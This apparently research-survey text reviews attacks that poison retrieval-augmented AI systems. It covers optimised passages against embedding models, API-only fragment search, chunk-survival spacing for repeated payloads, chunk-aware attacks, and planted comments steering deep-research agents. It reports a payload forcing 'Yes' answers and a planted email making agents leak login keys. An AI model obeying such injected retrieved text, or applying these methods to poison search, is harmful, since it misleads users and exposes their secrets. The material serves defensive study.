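Ben-Tov and Sharif also reused ten Harry Potter passages that they had optimised for MS MARCO questions. Each contained a payload criticising the main character. They inserted the passages into the text of the novels and loaded it into OpenWebUI, a chat application that searches a user's files. At least one planted passage reached the top three results for 65% of 20 new questions, compared with 5% for the payload alone, and 35% of the answers turned negative. These rates are imprecise with only 20 questions, but the passages clearly worked in a collection they had not been optimised for.

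### Which models are easier to attack

Contriever was by far the easiest model to attack: a single GASLITE passage reached the top ten for every unseen question on a topic. The planted passages had much longer vectors than ordinary ones, as expected for a model that scores by dot product, though this also makes them easier to filter out. Other dot-product models were also more vulnerable on average than cosine-similarity models, though to varying degrees. Ben-Tov and Sharif could not explain why text can produce very long vectors in some dot-product models but not in others.

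Many earlier attacks were tested mainly on Contriever, so their success rates may be a poor guide to other retrievers.

Among the models that use cosine similarity, E5 was consistently easier to attack than MiniLM. E5's vector space is anisotropic, meaning that its vectors crowd into a narrow range of directions, so even unrelated texts have high similarities. The payload that scored 0.016 on MiniLM scored 0.685 on E5. Ben-Tov and Sharif suggest that questions in a narrower range need fewer planted passages to cover them. But crowding also brings legitimate passages closer to the questions, which raises the similarity a planted passage needs to be retrieved, so the attacker doesn't necessarily gain.

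Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, found a similar pattern on MS MARCO. Across seven retrievers, the average similarity between random passages correlated at 0.91 with the success of planted ones. With so few models, some other difference between them could explain this. They also retrained a small model to lower its average similarity from 0.801 to 0.139, but this didn't make it consistently more stable when users misspelled or reworded their queries. They did not repeat the poisoning attack on the retrained model, so it is still unknown whether lowering the average similarity would stop planted passages.

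### Retrievers built on large language models

Most of the models above are small and based on BERT, a language model that reads text but doesn't generate it. The leading retrievers now use large language models (LLMs). Li and colleagues attacked six LLM-based retrievers and two older models using a version of HotFlip with full access to the weights. They planted 50 passages in each collection and tested unseen questions on all subjects. The table shows the retrieval rate at 20, in percent.

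| Retriever | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever (older type) | 94.8 | 89.3 | 99.5 |
| BGE-M3 (older type) | 21.2 | 6.1 | 55.0 |
| DIVER | 20.7 | 8.4 | 13.5 |
| Linq | 14.8 | 0.7 | 43.8 |
| ReasonEmbed | 11.9 | 10.1 | 24.1 |
| Qwen3 | 5.2 | 0.3 | 11.0 |
| ReasonIR | 3.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| GTE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Most of the LLM-based retrievers resisted the attack better than BGE-M3, but resistance varied widely among them. Within the Qwen3 family, size seems to help. On HotpotQA, the rate fell from 25.1% for the smallest model to 11.0% for the largest.

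GTE's zeros could mean that no 50 passages can cover so many subjects in its vector space, or that this search failed to find the right text. Putting the ideal vectors into the index, as Ben-Tov and Sharif did with other models, would distinguish these explanations. Li and colleagues tried and failed to reproduce GTE's resistance by changing how a Qwen3 model processes text. GTE's developers have not published its training details.

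The test is also the hardest of the three for an attacker. GASLITE has outperformed the earlier HotFlip-based attack. When Ben-Tov and Sharif used GASLITE against the smallest Qwen3 model, their passage reached the top ten for every known question. For unseen questions on a topic, the model was about as vulnerable as the average older one. The low rates in the table are therefore good evidence that a few passages can't rank highly in searches on every subject, but much weaker evidence that an LLM-based retriever will resist an attack on a single topic or question.

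### Attacks with only an API

Computing a gradient requires the model's weights, which companies such as OpenAI don't publish. But they sell access through an API, a service that returns the vector for any text a customer sends. An attacker can use these vectors to score as many candidate texts as they can afford.

In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues put a short fragment in front of the payload and choose its tokens with the cross-entropy method, a general technique for searching by repeated sampling. At first, every token in the vocabulary is equally likely at each position. The attacker draws thousands of random fragments, embeds each one with the payload attached, and compares the resulting vector with the vector of the target question. The attacker then uses the best-scoring fragments to update the token probabilities at each position and draws again. After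 several rounds, most of the probability falls on tokens that raise the similarity.

Optimising a fragment for one question takes at most 150,000 calls to the embedding model. Because the texts are short, this costs about $0.21 with the cheaper OpenAI and Voyage models and at most $0.76 with a more expensive Alibaba model. At the lower price, covering a thousand questions would cost $210.

Chang and colleagues tested 11 collections with one default embedding model, planting one malicious text for each of 100 questions per collection. Without an optimised fragment, the malicious text never reached the top five in any collection. Earlier work on prompt injection often skipped this retrieval step by placing the malicious text directly in the model's prompt. With an optimised fragment of five to ten tokens, the text reached the top five almost every time on seven collections. On MS MARCO and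 ArguAna, it needed about 15 tokens to reach the top five more than 80% of the time. ArguAna's queries are whole arguments averaging 193 words, so a short fragment can match even a very long query.

The remaining failures fit the condition for entering the top k. On MS MARCO, the fifth-best honest passage's similarity to the question averaged 0.82 when the attack failed and 0.75 when it succeeded. On NFCorpus, where the attack never failed, it averaged about 0.64.

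The comparison of eight embedding models used only FiQA, where the attack succeeded in 90% of cases with OpenAI's model and 100% with the other seven. Tests on the other collections all used a single model, so the evidence for near-perfect retrieval doesn't cover other combinations of model and collection. Every fragment also targeted a question the attacker already knew.

Getting the text retrieved did not always change the answer. Chang and colleagues used a payload instructing the language model to reply "Yes" to any question, and excluded questions the model already answered that way. Across about a dozen language models and the 11 collections, the answer attack rate ranged from 10% to 100%. The consequences can be worse when the model can also take actions. In another of their tests, a single planted email caused a group of GPT-4o agents to send out the user's secret login keys in more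 than 80% of trials.

In *TROPT*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) extended API attacks to unseen questions. They planted ten passages in a collection of about 8 million and optimised them for a sample of questions about Harry Potter. For OpenAI's model, they adapted a random search that other researchers had developed to make chatbots ignore their safety training. At least one passage reached the top ten for most unseen questions, both on OpenAI's model and on E5, whose weights they used. They tested only one topic and describe the experiment as a proof of concept, but it shows that an attacker can succeed without the weights or the exact question.

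The same paper compares 14 search methods on four embedding models. The three best came from research on chatbots and included GCG, which had performed worse than GASLITE in Ben-Tov and Sharif's earlier tests. Each method kept its chatbot settings and had limited computing time, so the new ranking doesn't establish which is strongest. It suggests, though, that higher success rates than those published are possible.

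An attacker can sometimes reuse optimised text instead of repeating the search. Chang and colleagues found that a fragment made for one payload also brought other payloads closer to the same question. In *Eyes-on-Me* (2026), the attacker once optimises the part that attracts the retriever, then swaps in new topics or instructions without optimising again. The method's attack success rate was 2.6 times that of earlier work.

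### Does the text work on a different model?

Optimised passages often work in collections the attacker has never seen, if the embedding model is the same. Zhong and colleagues optimised 50 passages against Contriever for Natural Questions, then planted them in other collections. At least one reached the top 20 for 94.1% of queries on FiQA and 69.6% on ArguAna.

A passage optimised against one embedding model almost never works on another. Zhong and colleagues found success rates below 0.5% even between Contriever and its fine-tuned version. Li and colleagues tested every pairing of their eight retrievers on three collections, and every rate was below 1%. This was true even for Contriever, although passages optimised against it succeeded almost every time.

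Chang and colleagues got very different results with fragments made for single questions on FiQA. Their published success rates average about 61% across all pairs of different models. Fragments made with OpenAI's model worked on Qwen3 models in 80% to 100% of cases, but fragments made with other models worked on OpenAI's in at most 30%. All the rates are multiples of 10%, which suggests that each pair was tested on only about ten questions, so individual rates are imprecise.

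Whether the text targets one question or many may explain most of this disagreement. A fragment aimed at one question can use related words, which any good embedding model places near that question. A passage that has to match hundreds of different questions has no such words to rely on, so the search probably exploits peculiarities of one model. No experiment has tested this explanation by changing only the number of questions.

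An attacker who doesn't know which embedding model a system uses can still paste the question into the passage, a method that doesn't depend on any one model. The attacker can often guess the model too, since many systems use one of a few popular ones. Switching to a different model would probably stop passages optimised for a whole topic or for general questions from working, but the operator would have to recompute every vector in the index.

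Optimised text doesn't rank well in lexical search either. When Zhong and colleagues ran BM25 on the collection containing the passages they had optimised against Contriever, none reached the top 20 for any question. Hybrid search therefore puts such passages at a disadvantage.

### How readable is the text?

Without an added constraint, the search chooses tokens only for their effect on the vector, so the text is usually gibberish. The passages Li and colleagues optimised against DIVER mix fragments of English, Chinese and other languages. The attacker keeps the payload separate, so it remains readable and a language model can still follow it. A person who opened the source would notice the gibberish at once.

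Short fragments are less conspicuous, and they may not need to stay in one piece. Chang and colleagues scattered the tokens of each fragment at random through the malicious text without optimising them again. The text still reached the top five in at least 80% of cases with five of the eight models. With OpenAI's model, the rate fell to 6%, apparently because its vectors depend much more on token position. Optimising the tokens for their scattered positions might recover some of the loss.

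Perplexity filters easily detect gibberish, and they removed ordinary GASLITE passages. Ben-Tov and Sharif then tried three ways to lower the passages' perplexity: penalising improbable text, limiting the optimised part to ten tokens, and allowing only tokens to which a language model assigned a high probability in context. On E5, all three versions kept most of the attack's success after filtering, though passages that get past the filter may still look strange to a person.

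## What happens when the document is cut into chunks?

A retrieval system cuts a long document into chunks before indexing it, so the retriever scores each chunk separately and never the whole document. A cut can leave the words that match the question in one chunk and the payload in the next. Most of the attacks described so far avoid this problem by planting texts short enough to fit in a single chunk. Cutting weakens a longer document that works only when its parts are read together, but it can help one that repeats a complete message, because each chunk containing the message has its own chance of ranking in the top k.

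### Where the cuts fall

Fixed-size chunking cuts the document after a set number of tokens or characters, even in the middle of a sentence. Overlapping chunking starts each chunk before the previous one ends, so the text near a boundary appears in both chunks. For example, with 200-token chunks and a 50-token overlap, a new chunk starts every 150 tokens.

Structural chunking cuts a document at sentence ends, paragraph ends or headings. *FreeChunker* (2025) describes a common version that adds whole sentences to a chunk until it passes a 256-token limit. Semantic chunking, a related method, compares sentence vectors and cuts where the subject seems to change. Either method should keep a one-sentence payload whole.

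Late chunking splits a document after the embedding model has read it. As *Context is Gold to find the Gold Passage* (2025) explains, the model processes the whole text in one pass, and the system then averages the token vectors within each chunk. A chunk that says only "it holds two litres" can therefore get a vector that reflects a kettle named three paragraphs earlier. The system still has to choose chunk boundaries, and *Chunking Strategies for Multimodal AI Systems* (2025) lists sentence detectors and markup tags among the ways to do so. Late chunking also needs a model that can read long texts, for example up to 8,192 tokens at once.

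Late chunking changes only a chunk's vector. The reranker and the language model still receive the chunk's text unchanged, so if a boundary splits a claim, each chunk gives them only part of it.

Anthropic's contextual retrieval changes the words too. Before indexing, it adds a short explanation to the start of each chunk, such as a note that the paragraph comes from the Ostrel's manual. According to *CRAwLeR* (2026), Anthropic found that this reduced retrieval failures in the top 20 by 35%. Adding a BM25 index of the same expanded text brought the reduction to 49%, and adding a reranker brought it to 67%. Chunk-level redundancy adds similar context by hand, so it can be an honest remedy for a weakness of chunking.

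### How often a passage survives

Suppose a system uses 200-token chunks without overlap, and the payload is a 40-token passage. The passage fits whole if it starts at one of the first 161 positions in a chunk, and a boundary cuts it if it starts at one of the other 39. If all starting positions are equally likely, the chance of a cut is 39/200, or 19.5%.

If an author repeats the passage every 200 tokens to put one copy in each chunk, all the copies sit at the same position relative to the chunk boundaries, so they are either all intact or all cut. With a random offset, the chance that every copy is cut is 19.5%, the same as for a single copy. The author can't easily choose the offset, because a menu or cookie notice that the system indexes with the page shifts everything after it.

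A small change in spacing removes this risk. If the copies start 210 tokens apart, each one starts ten tokens later in its chunk than the one before, and chunk boundaries can cut at most four out of ten.

To guarantee a whole copy of the 40-token passage in every full chunk, the copies must start at most 161 tokens apart. Any 200-token chunk has 161 starting positions that leave room for the passage, and a wider gap between copies could skip all of them. A 2,000-token document that opens with a copy then needs 13 copies, which take up 520 tokens, or 26% of the text.

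| Arrangement in 2,000 tokens | Copies | Share of the text | Result at the worst alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One every 200 tokens | 10 | 20% | No whole copy |
| One every 210 tokens | 10 | 20% | Six whole copies |
| One every 161 tokens | 13 | 26% | A whole copy in every full chunk |
| Two side by side | 2 | 4% | One whole copy |

The last row shows that two adjacent copies, 80 tokens in total, are enough to keep one copy intact. With 200-token chunks, at most one boundary can fall within those 80 tokens, and it can cut only one copy. The other arrangements use more text to put the passage in many chunks.

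For chunks of L tokens and a passage of p tokens, the widest safe spacing is L − p + 1. Over a long document, the copies take up p / (L − p + 1) of the text. For a 40-token passage, this is about 8% with 512-token chunks and 45% with 128-token chunks. A spacing that is safe for one chunk size is also safe for larger ones, so an author who doesn't know the size has to plan for the smallest likely one. The closer spacing this requires makes the page more tedious to read.

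Overlap between chunks gives the same protection even if the author repeats nothing. If 200-token chunks overlap by at least 39 tokens, a 40-token passage is always whole in at least one of them. With an overlap of 100 tokens, it is whole in two chunks at 61% of positions. Operators add overlap to keep legitimate sentences intact, but it works equally well for a payload.

A cut passage can still be useful, because one of its two fragments contains at least 20 of the passage's 40 tokens, and those may include the claim.

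### More chances and more places

Repetition helps a document in two ways. First, it gives the message more chances to enter the top k. Even identical copies get different scores, because the text around them differs from chunk to chunk. If each chunk had an independent 30% chance of reaching the top k, at least one of five chunks would get there 83% of the time, and at least one of ten would get there 97% of the time.

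Real chunks share the repeated passage, so they are not independent in this way. If the passage's wording is far from the question's, the chunks are likely to fail together, which makes the gain smaller than these figures. An author who words the message differently in each chunk would reduce this shared risk and cover more phrasings of the question.

The second gain is that one document can take several of the k places. In the earlier kettle example, the five best honest chunks scored 0.82, 0.79, 0.74, 0.71 and 0.66. Suppose the Ostrel page has five chunks that each score 0.75. With k at 3, only one gets in, because two honest chunks score higher. With k at 5, three get in and push out the honest chunks at 0.74, 0.71 and 0.66. The language model's input then contains the Ostrel's claim three times, alongside two honest passages, unless the system caps the number of places per source or selects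 for variety.

PoisonedRAG fills several of the top-k places with separate texts, each made of the question and a false answer. One long document could do the same if it repeated the question and a false answer in several of its chunks. This could matter where adding documents is harder than lengthening them, as in a company archive that accepts one manual per product.

*Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of placing copies of false documents in separate databases. The researchers tested 432 combinations of settings on 100 pairs of similar questions from HotpotQA and MS MARCO. In some tests, the system searched two databases containing the same honest documents. Planting the false documents in both databases rather than one raised the average answer attack rate by about 6 percentage points.

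The extra copies helped mainly because the amount of honest text stayed the same. The answer attack rate was only about 2 points higher with two poisoned databases than with one, because the second database also doubled the amount of competing honest text. Repeating a claim within one page is closer to the first case, because the author adds copies of the claim without adding anyone else's text.

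### Scoring a whole document

Some systems rank documents instead of chunks, so they need a rule for combining the chunk scores. One rule gives a document the score of its best chunk, and another adds up the scores of all its chunks.

Suppose a stuffed page has ten chunks that each score 0.5 because they all make the same vague claim. An honest review also has ten chunks. One contains a noise measurement and scores 0.9, while the other nine cover topics such as price and colour and score 0.2 each.

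| Scoring rule | Stuffed page | Honest review |
|---|---|---|
| Best chunk | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Sum of the best three | 1.50 | 1.30 |
| Sum of all ten | 5.00 | 2.70 |
| Average of all ten | 0.50 | 0.27 |

Under best-chunk scoring, another copy helps only if it scores higher than all the others. Under summed scoring, every copy adds its full score, as does any other chunk with a positive score, which favours long documents regardless of their content. Averaging removes the advantage of length, but the stuffed page still outranks the review because the review's chunks on price and colour lower its average.

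Summing chunk scores makes sense because a document that discusses a subject throughout is often more useful than one that mentions it once. Scoring by word counts is justified for the same reason. Both methods become less reliable when authors write to raise a document's score.

In *Dense X Retrieval*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied best-chunk scoring to units smaller than a passage. They split Wikipedia passages into sentences or single facts, searched these units, and scored each passage by its best unit. Their system then returned k different passages. Under such a rule, repetition can still give a text more chances to be retrieved, but not more than one place in the results.

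### Why small chunks hurt one text and help another

A guide to choosing a quiet kettle might have five sections, each on a different aspect of the question. As a simplification, suppose the sections' vectors are perpendicular and equal in length, and the vectors for the question and the whole guide both point in the direction of their sum. The whole guide then has a similarity of 1 to the question, but each section alone has a similarity of only 1/√5, or about 0.45, so cutting the guide into sections lowers its best score by more than half.

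By contrast, smaller chunks help a self-contained passage until they are too small to hold it and split it like any other text. Suppose each token of a 40-token passage contributes a vector of length 1 in the question's direction, and every other token contributes one in a single perpendicular direction. A 2,000-token document containing the passage then has a similarity of 0.02 to the question. The similarity rises to 0.24 for a 200-token chunk containing the whole passage, 0.55 for a 100-token chunk and 0.97 for a 50-token chunk.

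Dinzinger, Caspari and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Embedding Models on Noisy Input Texts*, measured this dilution by surrounding 41,371 passages from MS MARCO with text from other web pages. Each passage was about 72 tokens long and answered a query. With the embedding model Arctic M, the original passages gave an nDCG@10 of 79.6 out of 100. The table shows the results for the same passages inside 500-token documents.

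| Surrounding text | Passage at the start | In the middle | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a related subject | 80.0 | 68.2 | 62.5 |
| Unrelated | 46.5 | 6.4 | 4.3 |

Related text did far less damage than unrelated text, so a claim about a kettle should be easier to retrieve from a long page about kettles than from one about gardening. Using a larger model did not solve the problem, as the score of one with 7 billion parameters still fell from 83.0 to between 13.3 and 37.4 when the surrounding text was unrelated.

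Dinzinger and colleagues then compared ways of chunking the documents that contained unrelated text, using an embedding model that accepts long inputs. Indexing each document whole gave an nDCG@10 of 22.9. Semantic chunking raised it to 34.4, late chunking to 41.6 and fixed-size chunking to 44.5. When they cut exactly around the relevant passage, the score reached 78.6.

An operator can't make that perfect cut, because nobody has marked the relevant passage in advance. An author can come closer by writing a self-contained paragraph under its own heading, if the system cuts at headings. This works equally well whether or not the author is honest.

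Cutting can also harm short, legitimate documents. On TREC-COVID, whose documents average 318 tokens, fixed-size chunking lowered the score from 77.7 to 73.0, while late chunking kept it at 77.5. On NarrativeQA, whose documents average about 75,000 tokens, fixed-size chunking raised the score from 34.3 to 74.0, while late chunking raised it only to 40.6. Operators with long documents therefore have good reason to use ordinary chunks, even though these favor self-contained payloads.

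Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern with smaller units. Their smallest was the proposition, a single fact rewritten so that it makes sense alone. For example, "the tower" becomes "the Leaning Tower of Pisa." Averaged over five sets of questions, Contriever's top five passages included one with the answer for 43.0% of questions when it searched whole passages, 47.3% when it searched sentences, and 52.7% when it searched propositions.

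Propositions also average 11 words, against 21 for sentences, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the second gain came from naming the subject in full. Retrievers trained on questions paired with passages gained less. With one of them, GTR, the figure rose from 65.2% for passages to 68.0% for propositions. The advantage was larger for questions about rarely mentioned subjects, which suggests that an obscure product like the Ostrel would gain more from sentences that stand alone than a famous brand would.

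### An attack designed to survive chunking

*When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, the 2026 preprint by Nie and colleagues, tests what chunking and reranking do to planted documents. To measure the damage from chunking, it introduces the signal retention rate:

signal retention rate = best chunk's score / whole document's score.

Both scores are similarities to the target question. A rate near 1 means at least one chunk matches the question about as well as the whole document did. A low rate means the match depended on text that is now split across chunks. The guide with five perpendicular sections would have a rate of 0.45.

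Nie and colleagues measured the rate for 100 documents aimed at Natural Questions. With 128-character chunks, the median was 0.319 for PoisonedRAG, 0.343 for the fluent documents of *The RAG Paradox* and 0.297 for Joint-GCG, which optimises a text against the retriever and the language model together. Every document from these three attacks scored below 0.70, the level above which rerankers reliably kept a chunk.

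They then built an attack that accounts for chunking, called chunk-aware and rerank-consistent poisoning (CRCP). A language model drafts a document for the target question, and the method replaces tokens to improve the document's score. At every step, it cuts the document in several ways and scores the chunks on whether they match the question, rank well with a reranker and are coherent enough to stand alone. It also shifts the chunk boundaries at random and penalises text whose score changes when they move. In the main tests, the attacker can compute gradients on open models of the same type as the target system's, but doesn't know the target system's chunk size.

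CRCP's median retention rate was 0.807 with 128-character chunks and 0.947 with 512-character chunks. Even at the smaller size, only 7% of its documents fell below 0.70.

The next table shows how these differences affected answers. It gives the answer attack rate (%) on Natural Questions with GPT-4o, first with retrieval alone and then with chunking and reranking added.

| Attack | Retrieval alone | With chunking and reranking |
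|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 88.20 | 13.25 |
| *The RAG Paradox* | 90.17 | 15.13 |
| Joint-GCG | 94.33 | 32.16 |
| CRCP | 92.81 | 92.19 |

The three older attacks lost most of their effect, while CRCP lost almost none. The same happened on HotpotQA and MS MARCO, and with five other language models. The older attacks also did much less harm to correct answers once the system used chunking and reranking. PoisonedRAG lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 45.1% to 40.3%, while CRCP lowered it to 13.6%.

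CRCP did worse with small chunks. In tests on Natural Questions with GPT-4o, its rate was 80% to 85% with 128-character chunks, depending on the retriever and reranker, and about 89% to 94% with 512-character chunks. The 92.19% in the table is therefore more typical of the larger size. A 128-character chunk holds only a sentence or two, so even a document written to survive cutting may not fit a question's context, a claim and its support into one chunk.

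Late chunking lowered CRCP's rate further when chunks were small. With Contriever as the retriever, GPT-4o answering and the same reranker, the rates were:

| Chunk size in characters | Chunks embedded separately | Late chunking |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 80.2 | 70.3 |
| 256 | 85.3 | 80.2 |
| 512 | 90.8 | 88.7 |

Nie and colleagues explain that late chunking mixes the rest of the document into each chunk's vector, which dilutes a strong local match. They did not test a page that repeats the same message throughout, but by the same reasoning late chunking should do little against one, because the rest of the page would support the match.

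Four published defences also reduced CRCP's success without stopping it. On Natural Questions with GPT-4o, the answer attack rate fell from 92.2% to between 69.0% and 84.1%, depending on the defence.

### How far to trust these figures

The retention rates for PoisonedRAG are hard to reconcile with its design. Its texts begin with a copy of the question, and most search questions are shorter than 128 characters. The first chunk should therefore contain the whole question and match it at least as well as the full text does, for a rate of about 1 or more. The median of 0.319 suggests that the planted documents differed from the originals, or that the system didn't cut them according to the described method.

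The fall in PoisonedRAG's answer attack rate is easier to explain. Text that contains only the question rarely changes the answer, as Zou and colleagues found, and the reranker may discard the chunk with the false claim. But the comparison introduces chunking and reranking at the same time, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

Another limit of the retention rate is that it measures only how much of a document's score a chunk keeps, not whether the chunk scores high enough to enter the top k. A chunk that keeps 60% of a score of 0.9 and one that keeps 90% of a score of 0.6 both score 0.54. The rate also depends on the embedding model. With E5, which gives even unrelated texts high similarities, it could hardly fall to 0.3. The rate can exceed 1, because cutting away unrelated text raises the score of a self-contained passage.

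The answer scoring is also lenient. With retrieval alone, PoisonedRAG's answer attack rate was 88.2% and GPT-4o's accuracy was 32.6%. These add up to 120.8%, so at least a fifth of the replies must have counted as both correct and successfully attacked, perhaps because they mentioned both answers.

The preprint is also inconsistent about which part of CRCP matters most. Its text describes the reranker term as the most important, since removing it lowered the answer attack rate with GPT-4o from 92.2% to 55.8%. But in the accompanying table, removing the term for coherence within a chunk lowered the rate further, to 43.4%. The text reports drops of 19 points without the coherence term and 11 without the boundary term, while the table shows drops of almost 49 and about 31.

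In a separate test, reducing the reranker term to a quarter of its usual weight lowered the rate to 45.3%. This supports the term's importance, but the rate was even lower than when the term was removed entirely. The reduced term could have interfered with the others, but Nie and colleagues do not discuss this. The finding that cutting and reranking weaken attacks designed for whole documents is plausible, but the exact rates and the credit given to each part of CRCP need independent replication.

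### Other evidence on chunk size

*Confundo* also reports that older attacks lose much of their effect when a system splits documents into chunks. It trains a language model to write texts of at most 40 tokens, which the attacker plants inside an ordinary document. The target system uses 128-token chunks and passes the three highest-ranked to its own language model. By the same arithmetic as before, a chunk boundary would cut a 40-token text at 30% of possible positions.

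To prepare the model for chunking, the training splits each text at a random point, scores both halves and rewards the better one. The model learns to write texts in which either half can convey the claim, usually by stating it more than once. This repetition within a single passage adds only a few words.

On questions about Harry Potter, *Confundo* reached an answer attack rate of 88%, compared with 54% for the next best attack. Without the training for realistic processing, the retrieval rate fell only from 100% to 91%, but the answer attack rate fell to about 60%. One likely reason is that the retrieved fragments no longer contained a usable claim.

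Larger chunks made *Confundo* slightly less successful but some older attacks more successful. According to the paper, a large chunk is less likely to split a planted text but dilutes a short one. Reranking weakened *Confundo* only a little, leaving its answer attack rate at 78%. By contrast, older attacks collapsed under reranking in tests by Nie and colleagues, although those tests used different attacks, questions and rerankers.

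Pereira and colleagues, by contrast, found no consistent effect of chunking. Neither retrieval nor answers changed much between chunks of 512 and 768 tokens, or between overlaps of 64 and 100 tokens. The choice of retriever and language model mattered far more. Replacing BM25 with a dense retriever lowered the average answer attack rate by about 7 percentage points, and changing the language model shifted it by about 17.

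Much of this apparent disagreement comes from differences in chunk size. Nie and colleagues measure chunks in characters, and an English token averages roughly four characters, so their chunks hold about 32 to 128 tokens. The largest is about the size of the standard chunk in *Confundo*, and the smallest chunk that Pereira and colleagues tested is about four times that size.

Their planted texts were single paragraphs, and passages in MS MARCO average about 72 tokens, so most texts probably fitted in one chunk at either size. Both overlaps were also large enough to keep any 40-token claim whole in at least one chunk. Their result is good evidence that an operator gains little by moving from 512 to 768 tokens, but it doesn't show what happens when chunks are about as long as the payload.

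### Does repeating the same passage work?

No published experiment appears to have tested verbatim copies of a passage at chunk-length intervals. The spacing arithmetic shows where whole copies would end up, but not how often a retriever would return them or how the repetition would affect a language model.

*Confundo* comes closest to testing repetition within a single document. It varied the number of planted texts per question, each different from the others, and adding more helped only marginally. But one text already had a retrieval rate of 100% and an answer attack rate of 88%, which left little room for improvement. Repetition could help much more when a single passage often misses the top k, as an ordinary advertisement would.

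Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes a related technique used against Microsoft 365 Copilot. "RAG spraying" spreads content across many subjects so that an assistant retrieves some of it for many different questions. Ravia says this made retrieval more likely but gives no rates.

A controlled test would keep the document's length and subject fixed and vary only the number of copies, their spacing and the chunk size. It would need to record both whether the document appears in the top k and how many places it fills, because the usual retrieval rate at k is the same for one place as for five. It should also compare identical copies with reworded ones, since many systems remove exact duplicates and a reworded copy may match questions that the original doesn't.

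## Does this work on live search engines and AI assistants?

Text written to be retrieved does reach live AI assistants, and some of them repeat it. The tactic works best on questions that few other pages answer. Laboratory tests could not settle whether such text would reach live assistants, because even the API-only attacks targeted collections the researchers had assembled. A live assistant searches a web index with its own ranking rules and spam filters, and outsiders can't see what it retrieves.

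The evidence includes simulations that alter what an agent receives from a real search engine, small tests in which people published false claims and then questioned live assistants, and observations of companies that sell this service. A simulation can record separately whether the agent retrieved a text and whether it used the text. Tests on live assistants show only the answer and its citations. A citation is good evidence of retrieval, but an assistant can retrieve a page without citing it.

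### Adding text to pages that agents already read

A deep-research agent turns one question into many web searches and writes a report from the results. An attacker can't predict those searches, but Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) found in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* that related questions often lead to the same pages. They ran 176 questions in 11 topic groups through three open-source agents. Between 17% and 23% of the pages retrieved came from sites such as Reddit and YouTube, where anyone can post. In at least ten of the groups, each agent retrieved at least one such page for several questions.

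The researchers then simulated an attacker who adds a comment to the page that came up most often. The agents searched the real web, and whenever a search returned that page, the software added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business to the snippet the agent received. In a second version, it altered three pages per topic. The table gives percentages.

| Agent | Pages altered | Runs that retrieved the text | Reports naming the product, if retrieved | Reports naming the product, all runs |
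|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 1 | 60.6 | 50.6 | 30.7 |
| Co-STORM | 3 | 66.1 | 61.9 | 40.9 |
| STORM | 1 | 76.2 | 48.6 | 37.1 |
| STORM | 3 | 87.5 | 52.4 | 45.8 |
| OmniThink | 1 | 57.4 | 37.8 | 21.7 |
| OmniThink | 3 | 78.7 | 41.7 | 32.8 |

When the agent had retrieved the planted text, 38% to 51% of reports named the invented product with one altered page, and 42% to 62% did with three. The paper's abstract calls the first range a citation rate, but it is the rate at which reports named the product. No report named the product unless the agent had retrieved the planted text, so the last column is the retrieval rate multiplied by the rate of use.

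Repeating the text on several pages increased both its retrieval and its use. For OmniThink, most of the gain came from retrieval, which rose by 21 percentage points. For Co-STORM, more of it came from use, perhaps because some runs retrieved the same recommendation from two sources.

The extra pages helped retrieval less than they would have if all three had appeared independently and as often as the first. In that case, at least one would have appeared in more than 90% of runs for every agent. But the second and third pages appeared less often than the first, and on some topics hardly any user-written page appeared repeatedly. Repetition across pages therefore has the same limit as repetition across chunks, because when one copy isn't retrieved, the others tend not to be either.

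Planting more copies doesn't always produce more mentions. When the researchers altered every page from a topic's main forum, OmniThink retrieved the planted text in 86.4% of runs but named the product in only 20.0% of its reports, fewer than when they altered a single page. OmniThink keeps only the pieces of text most similar to each section of its report, so it can discard a planted comment after retrieving it.

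The text still influenced reports when it was a small part of a longer page. In another test, the researchers added about 130 words to the end of full Reddit threads. These words made up 0.5% to 3.9% of what the agents retrieved, yet the reports named the product in 30% to 53% of the runs that retrieved them.

The topic also affected how often the agents recommended an invented product. When they retrieved the text, they recommended an invented roadside-assistance service in 45% to 100% of reports, depending on the agent, but an invented cryptocurrency in at most 30%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the language model is less likely to accept claims about an unknown cryptocurrency.

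The page in these tests already ranked well, so the planted words did nothing to get it retrieved. The study shows that an attacker may not need stuffing if a page that already ranks well accepts comments, but it doesn't show that stuffing works on a live search engine.

The simulation made the attack easier by choosing pages from each agent's own search records. An outsider would have to guess those pages from ordinary searches. It also assumed that moderators would leave the comment up and that the search engine would show it in the snippet. All three agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The researchers did not attack commercial agents, but they examined those agents' citations. User-written pages made up 12.1% of citations in Gemini Deep Research but only 0.4% (3 of 748) in OpenAI's equivalent, so the same attack may have far fewer opportunities to work on OpenAI's agent.

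### False claims on live assistants

Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, tested live assistants with an article on his personal website called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs". The article claimed that competitive hot-dog eating was popular among technology journalists, and it ranked him first. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he says that the site doesn't get much traffic. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI Overviews above Google's search results repeated the claim, according to his BBC article, which Search Engine Journal quotes. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it.

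The assistants that repeated the claim had almost certainly retrieved it, because he had only just invented it. Claude's result is harder to interpret, because it may have either missed the page or retrieved it and rejected the claim.

The cause is less certain in an earlier hoax. In 2024, a team led by a University of Gothenburg researcher uploaded two fake studies of an invented skin condition, "bixonimania". Within weeks, chatbots were describing it as real, according to Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*. The short delay suggests retrieval, but his account doesn't rule out training data as the source of some answers.

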